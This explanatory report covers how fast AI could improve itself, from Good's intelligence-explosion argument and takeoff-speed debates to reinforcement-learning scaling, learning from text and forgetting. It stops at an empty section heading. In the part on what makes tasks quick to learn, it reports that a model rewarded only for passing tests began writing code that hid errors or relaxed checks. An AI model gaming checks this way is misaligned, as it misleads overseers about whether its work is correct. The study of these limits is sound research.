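# How fast could an AI improve itself by experiment and study, and what would slow it down?

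## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself by experiment and study?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build the next one. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and improve, and concluded that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

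Parts of the process are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that revise their own answers, train on text they generated, rewrite the software around them or carry out AI research. Three quarters of those papers appeared in 2026. Whether such activities could quickly take AI far beyond human ability depends on how long each round of improvement takes and whether it makes the next round easier or harder.

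### How a model learns, and what it needs computing power for

Most current AI systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which *Understanding AI*, an introductory guide, likens to knobs. Even the modest open models in the Llama family have 7 billion or 70 billion weights.

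Training sets the model's weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a program shows the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that actually follows, and shifts the weights very slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this step an enormous number of times, over a large part of the text on the internet.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. The score often comes from a verifier, which is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, the rules of a game, or another model. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics,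 where a computer can check answers. When training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights, so everyone who uses the model runs the same ones.

All of this takes computing power, or compute, which AI developers divide among three uses. Training compute is used to produce models that people will use. Experimental compute is used for trial runs that test research ideas, most of which never reach a product. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including any that work as AI researchers. All three draw on the same supply of chips, so a company that runs more models as researchers has less compute left to test their ideas.

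Better methods let a developer get more from the same amount of compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation is needed to reach a given level of ability, and it doubles when the same result takes half the computation. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is one doubling about every nine months, though matching an old model's skill at predicting text is a narrow test of progress.

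### Three routes to improvement

A system can get better within a single task while its weights stay fixed. A coding agent, for example, runs a test, reads the error message, writes itself a note and tries again, all within seconds or minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that a revised answer helps only until the episode ends, whereas changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, memory files and code around the model) can accumulate indefinitely. But there is probably a low limit on how much these changes can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improvement, considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own harness, and judges that the agent is very unlikely to keep improving for long unless the model itself changes.

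Learning from practice or reading does change the model. The system works through problems or takes in new text, and a training run uses the results to make lasting changes to the weights. This may take hours for a small adjustment and months for a large run. The gain is limited by the quality of the training signal, so a model that practises against a faulty scorer learns the scorer's faults. The distinction between this route and the previous one is somewhat blurred, since some experimental systems briefly update their weights while they work on a user's question.

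The remaining route is research that produces a better successor. It yields new methods, such as a cheaper way to pretrain, that any later model can benefit from. The cycles are longer and vary far more in length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* estimates that designing better pretraining takes months, while designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. AI already does a good deal of the labour. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software, according to an Anthropic essay that Chen and colleagues cite. According to the same essay, the systems are still held back by the difficulty of choosing which problems matter.

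Progress by one of these routes can help with another. Research may produce a better way to practise, and the record of an agent's work on one task may become training data for the next model.

### Good's argument and the premise it leaves out

The classic case for expecting an explosive result comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With one step filled in, it runs as follows:

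1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can. If humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to each one after that.
5. Therefore there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

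The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing step in Good's argument. In *The Singularity* (2010), he also identified an assumption that the argument depends on but Good never stated. He called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is false, each machine may well still be better than the last, but the improvements could shrink because each is so much harder to find.

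Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 percent gain in one generation leads to only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said it would, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent, however many generations there are.

The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains are close to any physical limit. He also noted that the thesis need not hold forever, since a hundred sizeable steps, say, could be enough to reach superintelligence. Measurement is a more awkward problem. An argument that succeeds on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as the logarithm of the first, so anyone who claims that gains are "proportionate"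 has to say on which scale.

Even if the argument succeeds, we can infer little from it about how fast AI would improve. Chalmers allowed decades for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman machines, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

### The dispute over speed

In late 2008, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about how fast an AI could improve itself. The e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects the posts.

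Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, compared self-improvement to reinvesting the income from a bond. An investor who spends the income gets the same amount every year, while one who buys more bonds with it gets compound growth. Human researchers improve technology with brains that stay much the same, but an AI that improved its own thinking would be reinvesting. He expected this process either to stall quickly or to "go FOOM", his term for an extremely rapid rise. Gradual improvement at a pace humans could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect that.

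One reader objected in the comments that the growth rate in a compound-interest equation can take any value, so no sharp line separates slow from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a moderate pace while also holding that nobody can predict the trajectory in numbers. He answered that these are different tasks, since one can doubt that an asteroid will pass through a small region of space without knowing its path. That is a fair answer if the range of moderate paces is small, but he offered no measurement to show that it is.

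According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention opens the way to others. He described human history as a series of periods of exponential growth, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, and he did not expect growth to stay at its present rate. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one system could get far ahead of everything around it.

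A decade later, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a middle position in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so slightly worse AI will come first and will already transform the world. On that reasoning, an AI that improves itself slowly should come before one that does so quickly. He calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for past cases in which output doubled without such a slower doubling beforehand, and found them only before 3,000 BC.

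### Takeoff, acceleration and infinity

Much of the confusion in later debates comes from treating several different claims as one.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within months or a year or two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term more narrowly, reserving "fast" for minutes to days and calling months or years "moderate". The term refers only to speed. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes speed from continuity because a very rapid rise can still follow a smooth and predictable curve.

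The term "recursive self-improvement" refers to the loop itself, whatever its pace. It includes cases in which humans still do most of the work and cases in which the gains soon run out.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it occurs exactly when, with those inputs held fixed, a 1 percent rise in the level of the technology raises the amount of new improvement per year by more than 1 percent. If the two rise equally, growth continues at a steady percentage rate. If improvement rises by less, growth slows.

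Growth to infinity in finite time is a stronger claim still. It means the curve passes every finite level before a particular date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the standard example in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on the new machines then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but the model shows what an explosive trend would look like until some limit stopped it.

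Full automation of AI research would not necessarily bring all of this about, because each step could fail. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example of assuming that it would. AI systems might be able to do every research job as well and as cheaply as people, while regulation or slow adoption kept them from doing it. If they took over the work but found no further improvements, there would be no better successor and therefore no recursive self-improvement. If they found improvements of 10 percent every year, the loop would be complete and progress would be exponential, but there would be no self-sustaining acceleration because the growth rate would never rise. If the gains shrank in the way Chalmers describes, progress would almost stop.

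Improvement can also accelerate without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that when improvement comes in separate rounds, growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of a round shrinks towards zero fast enough. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling could take less than a month. Speed would rise 32-fold in just under four years and then double every month, which is a factor of about 4,000 a year, but it would still be finite at every date.

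A fast takeoff may not require acceleration. If automation made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before.

### What could slow the loop

Hardware is the most tangible limit. AI researchers can propose ideas far faster than a fixed stock of chips can test them. If experimental compute and research ability are complements, meaning that a shortage of one holds back the other, then better AI researchers would mostly add to the number of experiments waiting to run.

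Diminishing returns would apply even with unlimited chips. In semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort because the easier improvements came first. We need measurements to tell how strongly the same pattern holds for AI software and whether better AI researchers can offset it.

Software limits come from how the systems learn and work. A common one is that a system has no reliable way to check its own output. Chen and colleagues describe an influential early finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Almost every new system in the survey relies on an external check, such as running the code or consulting a source. These checks work well for a program that passes or fails tests, but much less well for a research proposal whose value may not be clear for months.

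## How fast can a system learn a skill by practice?

Reinforcement learning is a loop of attempt, score and weight update, repeated many times. As a rule of thumb:

learning time ≈ (number of trials needed × time per trial) ÷ number of trials running in parallel

A developer can therefore speed up learning by adding machines, making each trial faster, or improving sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from each example or trial. Extra machines help only up to a point, because practice has to proceed in rounds. A system learns less from a million attempts made as a beginner than from a million made while improving.

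### Learning to play games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It started with random weights and was given only the rules of each game. Before every move, it ran 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. This search tended to find better moves than the network's first guess, so training adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the games' results. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

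For each game, 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips played the practice matches while another 64 trained the network.

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier top program | Same games, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours | about 5 years |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours | about 7 years |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours | about 19 years |

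The last column is the training time multiplied by 5,000, which assumes that each chip played one game at a time. This assumption fits the speed of play. Each chess move took AlphaZero 40 milliseconds, so a game of 90 moves (45 by each side) lasted 3.6 seconds, and 44 million such games add up to five years of play.

Parallel hardware cut those years to hours, but the number of games remained enormous. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a professional who plays five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play 21 million.

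EfficientZero, a game-playing program, learned Atari video games from about two hours of play each. Its average score was 194 percent of the human reference score, and its median across the games was 109 percent. DQN, an earlier Atari program, needed 500 times as much data for similar results. That was 200 million video frames, or 38.5 days of continuous play, according to *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021).

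EfficientZero learned more from each frame by predicting what would happen next in the game. A game score is a single number that may rarely change, but EfficientZero also had to predict an internal summary of the next screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. It could then use this learned model of the game to plan without playing the moves. The two hours include only playing time, not computing time.

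Both of these older programs learned in small environments with fixed rules. Since late 2024, developers have relied heavily on the same practice loop to improve language models, whose tasks are longer and harder to score.

### How language models practise

In a typical set-up, the model makes several attempts at the same problem and the training program compares them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mostly used rounds of 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. The program subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. It then makes the steps in the successful attempts slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely.

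If all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at a 10 percent success rate the chance is over 80 percent. The model also learns nothing from problems it always solves, and Khatri and colleagues got better results by permanently dropping any problem with a pass rate of 90 percent or more.

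This is why developers pretrain language models before having them practise, rather than starting from random weights as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. Random text would almost never earn a reward, and pretraining supplies the early successes. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the effect of pretraining by training small models on human chess games and then having them practise chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining improved faster during practice and scored higher after the same amount of it. The best share of compute for practice depended on the total compute, and for one small model it rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total grew.

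Each attempt can also be very long. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes rounds of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, about 25,000 in all. Attempts averaged about the length of a novel, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some took much longer than others, so once a round had enough finished attempts, the system paused the rest and resumed them in the next round. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, the attempts and the weight updates each accounted for a little under 44 percent of the cost, and grading accounted for the rest.

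### Where the gains flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, on measuring how results improve with compute. They found S-shaped curves of this form:

pass rate = S + (A − S) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

S is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling and C is the compute spent so far. M is the compute at which a run has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run needs 9 times M to get 90 percent of the possible gain, and 99 times M to get 99 percent.

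A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour training run closely predicted the second half. But the level at which performance plateaus depends on the method and the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised that level from 52 to 61 percent. A larger model overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the practice compute. A plateau in one run is therefore weak evidence that a skill has reached its limit.

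Other developers report that results rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows this kind of growth on training tasks as practice continues, and smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. Such a line has no ceiling, but returns still diminish, because each gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

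The middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line on such a plot, so it is hard to tell early which one a run will follow. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to two runs, then continued each run to nearly twice the compute. The run that practised only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also practised coding flattened. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues' predictions were easier to make because they fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems.

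The gains on practical work can still be large. Reinforcement learning raised the score of Xiaomi's larger model on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6 percent, at a cost of $2.6 million. It raised the smaller model's score from 48.7 to 65.7 percent for $0.9 million. Both scores rose steadily with spending.

### How far a skill carries over

Most of the evidence suggests that practice in one area does not improve everything else, so a developer cannot count on building every skill by training only on the tasks that are easiest to score. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that practising mathematics helped with easier and harder mathematics but had a negligible effect in other domains. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems, and on many unrelated tests one model improved while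 the other got worse.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained five versions of an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, each on a different set of tasks. On the main tests for each skill, the gains ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Some of them were surprisingly narrow:

- The coding version improved from 86.9 to 92.1 percent on one test of software repair but did not improve on another, SWE-bench Verified.
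- The chart-reading version gained 11.2 points on a test when it could crop images and run code, and only 0.2 points without those tools.
- The document-reading version gained 8 points on office automation, which it had never practised. It also broke the rules of those tasks more often, in 40 percent of cases compared with 35 percent before.

Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the practice tasks and four of the twelve main tests. The company has an interest in large gains, so the reported failures to transfer are more believable.

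More varied practice may help skills transfer. Xiaomi trained a model to code in four different harnesses and then tested it in three others. Its average success rate in the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50 to 66 percent during training. However, this is transfer between tools for the same job, not between kinds of work.

Researchers also disagree about whether practice creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. If it only makes existing ones more reliable, pretraining limits what practice can achieve. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's solutions before and after it practised mathematics, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But 13 percent of the model's answers after practice followed a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts.

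If a trained model uses a strategy that the original model didn't use in 16 attempts, the strategy may have been rare in the original rather than absent. When Cheng and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model often solved more problems than the trained one, especially in mathematics. But on a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, practice raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles, practice brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, though it also reinforced some wrong ones.

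Practice can evidently make a rare success common, which matters a great deal when the model is used. But it is a slow way to find a solution the model never produces, because there is nothing to reward.

### Did recent progress depend on a low starting point?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, notes that time horizons used to double every seven months but doubled about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. The post links the faster pace to the growth of reinforcement learning and forecasts a return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

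The argument depends on developers having used little compute for practice at first. In 2025 The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put the typical reasoning phase, which is largely reinforcement learning, at 10^23 to 10^24 operations, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26 in total. If practice takes 1 percent of the training compute, increasing it tenfold adds only 9 percent to the total. Increasing it a hundredfold almost doubles the total, and increasing it a thousandfold makes the total about eleven times as large. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*.

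Developers moved quickly through the range where practice used little compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and o3, two OpenAI models released within months of each other. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated in 2025 that at such a pace, the compute used for practice could match the largest total training budgets in perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets.

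The arithmetic is sound, but it describes spending, and progress also depends on how well developers use the compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, and that there is little data on how it scales. The forum post adds that progress could stay fast because developers sped up AI by finding a new use for a small part of their compute, and they could make another such discovery.

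The 2026 results support only part of the slowdown view. Muse Spark's straight line and the flattening run at Berkeley show that each further gain from a given method takes more resources. But Xiaomi's models were still improving as resources increased, and Mehta and Chen used new tasks to get sizeable gains from a model that NVIDIA had already trained extensively. Results from single models cannot show whether the field has slowed. METR's data were ambiguous in early 2026. Readers of the forum post noted that the trend for tasks completed 80 percent of the time seemed to have returned to its earlier slope after o3, while the usual 50 percent measure showed no clear slowdown.

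### What makes a task quick to learn

A fast simulator makes the largest difference to how long practice takes. If each of AlphaZero's chess games had taken a day, as a physical test might, 5,000 machines would have needed 24 years to play them all.

The score also has to be clear and hard to cheat. When Xiaomi rewarded its model only for passing software tests, the model increasingly wrote code that hid errors or relaxed checks to pass the tests. Its attempts also grew so long that many hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. Xiaomi then added a grader that compared the successful attempts and gave more credit to the better ones. The model wrote smaller and cleaner changes, and its pass rate kept rising for longer.

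Finally, the learner needs some early success. AlphaZero could start from random play because every decisive game has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model may fail every attempt at a hard problem, so developers need a steady supply of tasks that it solves sometimes but not always. A model can write such tasks for itself, although the gains tend to level off.

Trials in AI research can be very short or very long. An attempt to speed up a piece of code takes minutes, and a computer can time the result and check that the output is unchanged. A new pretraining method may need a long and expensive training run, which counts as a single trial, before anyone knows whether it works at full scale.

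## How much can a system learn by reading and study?

Reading gives a model much more frequent feedback than practice does. A long coding attempt may earn a single score, whereas a model learning from text predicts every token, and the training program can check each prediction against the actual text. Nobody has to build a scorer, and the model can learn even if it doesn't succeed at first. The drawback is that models need a lot of text.

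### How much people and models read

*Dutch Author Recognition Test*, a paper on reading habits, cites measurements from over 300 families in which adults said about 12,500 words a day to children under three. At that rate a person would hear 82 million words by the age of 18. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the figure at under 100 million words by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 350 million words by college age. *How Many Words Do We Know?* points out that someone who reads constantly meets far more words than someone who gets all their language from conversation.

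The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens (DeepSeek, 2026). At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 25 trillion words, or 70,000 to 300,000 times as many as a person encounters by adulthood. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need 190,000 years to read them all.

This comparison is unfair to the models in several ways. Evolution has already shaped a child's brain, while a model starts from random weights. Children also see, touch and hear the things people are talking about. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained only on transcripts of what young children heard. Their grammar was acceptable, but they did worse on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text, as one would expect if children learn much of that by looking around. A large model also ends up knowing far more than any person,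 including law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the gap in words per fact learned is probably smaller than the gap in total words.

A fairer test is to see what it takes to teach something new to a pretrained model, which has a head start of its own.

### Studying in context and studying in the weights

A quick way for a model to learn new material is to have it in its context, the text it can see while it works. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented facts that they could not already know, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Without the fact in its prompt, a small model answered 4 percent of questions correctly under lenient marking. Adding the fact to the prompt raised this to 91 percent after a single reading, with no change to the model's weights.

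Context has a size limit, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can hold a million tokens, which is several long novels but only one part in 33 million of its training text. In the standard design, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek reduced this computation by compressing the stored text. At full length, V4-Pro does 27 percent as much computation per token as the previous model and uses 10 percent as much memory for the context. Learning from context is also temporary. An agent can save notes to a file and reload them in its next session, but they take up space in the context every time.

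Training on the material changes the weights, so the knowledge lasts and takes up no context. But learning this way takes much more than one reading. According to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), models still need billions of tokens of further pretraining to take in a new body of facts. New training can also damage what a model has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because many facts and skills depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one may harm others.

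### A model that writes its own study notes

Students often learn better from their own notes than from rereading a textbook. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, applied this idea to a model with 7 billion weights. Their method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a paragraph and lists its implications, including restatements and inferences. It does this five times, which gives five sets of notes.
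2. For each set, a training program makes a copy of the model and trains it briefly on the notes. To save work, it adjusts only a small add-on to the weights.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the paragraph without seeing it, and a program marks the answers. The program repeats the training and test three times, because the results vary by chance.
4. The program keeps the best set of notes for each paragraph, then trains the original model to write more notes like those.

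Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds, each covering 50 paragraphs. They then tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the paragraphs out of view.

| Material the model trained on | Each paragraph separately | All 200 together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The paragraph alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The paragraph and the model's own notes, before the two rounds | 39.7 | 41.0 |
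| The paragraph and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The paragraph and the model's own notes, after the two rounds | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on a paragraph alone taught the model almost nothing, even though it could understand the paragraph when it had the text in view. Adding notes of any kind produced about half of the gain when the model studied paragraphs separately, and most of it when the model studied all 200 together. The rest came from learning to write better notes, though further rounds of that training helped less.

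Each update, with its test, took 30 to 45 seconds, about as long as a person could take to read one of these paragraphs. A full round needed 750 updates and took about six hours on two NVIDIA H100 chips. The method also needs questions and reference answers for every paragraph in the training rounds, which most texts lack. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the text in view. The quality of those questions would then limit the quality of its notes.

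The separate tests used a fresh copy of the model for each paragraph. When one copy studied eight paragraphs in a row, its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell but never collapsed. SEAL has no component designed to prevent this.

### Recent work on forgetting

O'Neill and colleagues tested forgetting more directly by training a model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One version of the training repeated a single statement of each fact in two formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for the model trained on varied examples. Answers that stated the fact without answering the question got no credit.

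The reason for this difference is rather surprising. In a follow-up test, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, and changed the style of training separately for the first fact and the later ones. Retention of the first fact depended almost entirely on how the model learned the later ones:

| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
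| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So narrow, repetitive training seems to cause the damage, and a developer can reduce it by varying the new material. Some of the apparent forgetting is a failure to use knowledge that is still there. The repeated-statement training had made the sentence stating each fact more likely, and the model typically kept 69 percent of that increase even for facts on which it failed every question.

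Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, found that the damage from training on new text was concentrated in the weights that score each possible next token, specifically those for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A one-line change to the training algorithm removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, without reducing what the models learned. The change has to operate during training, since repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5 percent. The results come from models with up to 12 billion weights, and the fix is aimed at cases where the new text leaves much of the vocabulary unused.

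An older remedy for forgetting is replay, mixing some of the original training text in with the new. Even a small share greatly reduces forgetting, according to *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. In one of Han and colleagues' tests, replay and the new algorithm together removed 80 percent of the forgetting. Outside researchers often can't use replay because they don't have the original text. A company improving its own model does have it, so forgetting is probably a smaller obstacle to recursive self-improvement than the academic results suggest.

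### Getting more from the same text

The supply of human writing grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3 percent and the compute used for pretraining quadruples. The paper therefore studies how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. Most of its experiments used 200 million tokens, which is within the range of what a young person hears and reads.

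Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual way to lower it is to enlarge the model and train it on the same text several times. This worked at first, but then the models began to overfit, learning the peculiarities of the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. The lowest loss was 3.75.

Two changes helped. The first was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorising by pulling every weight slightly towards zero during training. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. The second was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. Models that start from different random weights learn different patterns, so together they capture more. With unlimited models of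 unlimited size, the estimated floor was 3.17.

The standard approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match that floor. Nobody can train infinitely many models, but a group of five, each with 1.4 billion weights, achieved a 3.75-fold saving. These savings are substantial but far smaller than the gap between models and people, which is a factor of 70,000 or more.

Kim and colleagues also continued pretraining an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and working together averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the single model used the original training settings. Better settings and repeated reading alone raised the score of one model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 35.8 percent.

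Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured where the benefit of rereading runs out. They spent over 250,000 GPU-hours on models with 14 million to 600 million weights and fitted this formula:

effective text = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

D is the amount of fresh text, r is the number of extra readings, and R is the most that extra readings can add, as a multiple of D. For a model with 600 million weights and 20 fresh tokens per weight, the fit gives an R of about 4. Four extra readings then make the text as useful as 3.5 times as much fresh text, ten make it as useful as 4.7 times as much, and no number of readings can make it as useful as more than 5 times as much.

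R shrinks as models grow. Extrapolating the formula to 3 billion weights gives an R of about 2. For small models with little data, having another model paraphrase the text works better than rereading it, but the extrapolation suggests paraphrasing barely helps models with 7 billion weights or more when text is plentiful.

Kim and colleagues were more optimistic, and projected that their savings would persist with larger amounts of text. Both results can be right, because Qin and colleagues tested only rereading and paraphrasing, not combining several models. But neither group trained a model close to the size of the leading ones, so the limit for those is still unknown. Developers can also improve the text itself, for example by having a model select the most instructive web pages. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reviews this practice.

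### Many readers, one model

Unlike people, AI systems can merge what separate copies have learned into one model. DeepSeek started from one pretrained model and trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. It then combined them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the predictions of others. The combined model wrote its own answers, and training moved its prediction for each token closer to the specialists'. Kim and colleagues used another form of distillation to compress eight models into a single model the size of one of them, which kept 83 percent of the benefit of using all eight.

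Distillation has been less successful at getting models to retain individual facts. O'Neill and colleagues put each new fact in the prompt of a teacher copy of the model, then trained a student copy to match the teacher's predictions without the fact in its prompt. After twenty facts, the students correctly answered between 13 and 31 percent of questions about the earlier ones, depending on the method, compared with 46 percent for direct training on varied examples.

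For now, the fastest way for copies of a model to share what they read is to exchange written notes. A thousand copies could each study a different set of papers in parallel and write a 1,000-token summary. Together the summaries would fill a million-token context, and every copy could use them the same day. To teach the model much more than fits in that context, a developer has to gather the new material, have a model restate it in many forms, mix in older text and run more training. An AI research team could therefore keep up with new results almost immediately, but expertise too large for its notes would grow only as often as the developer retrained the model.

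## Why does training on one's own output level off?

A developer who runs short of suitable text or tasks can have the model produce its own. In its purest form, this kind of self-training is a closed loop, with no outside information:

1. The model writes a set of problems, or takes them from a list without answers.
2. It attempts each problem several times.
3. It judges the attempts, either by scoring them or by treating its most common answer as correct.
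4. Training makes the chosen answers more likely, and the next round starts with the updated model.

If a model could keep improving indefinitely by training on its own output, it could improve as fast as computers could run it, without new data or experiments. In published tests, this usually works for only a few rounds.

### The solver-verifier gap

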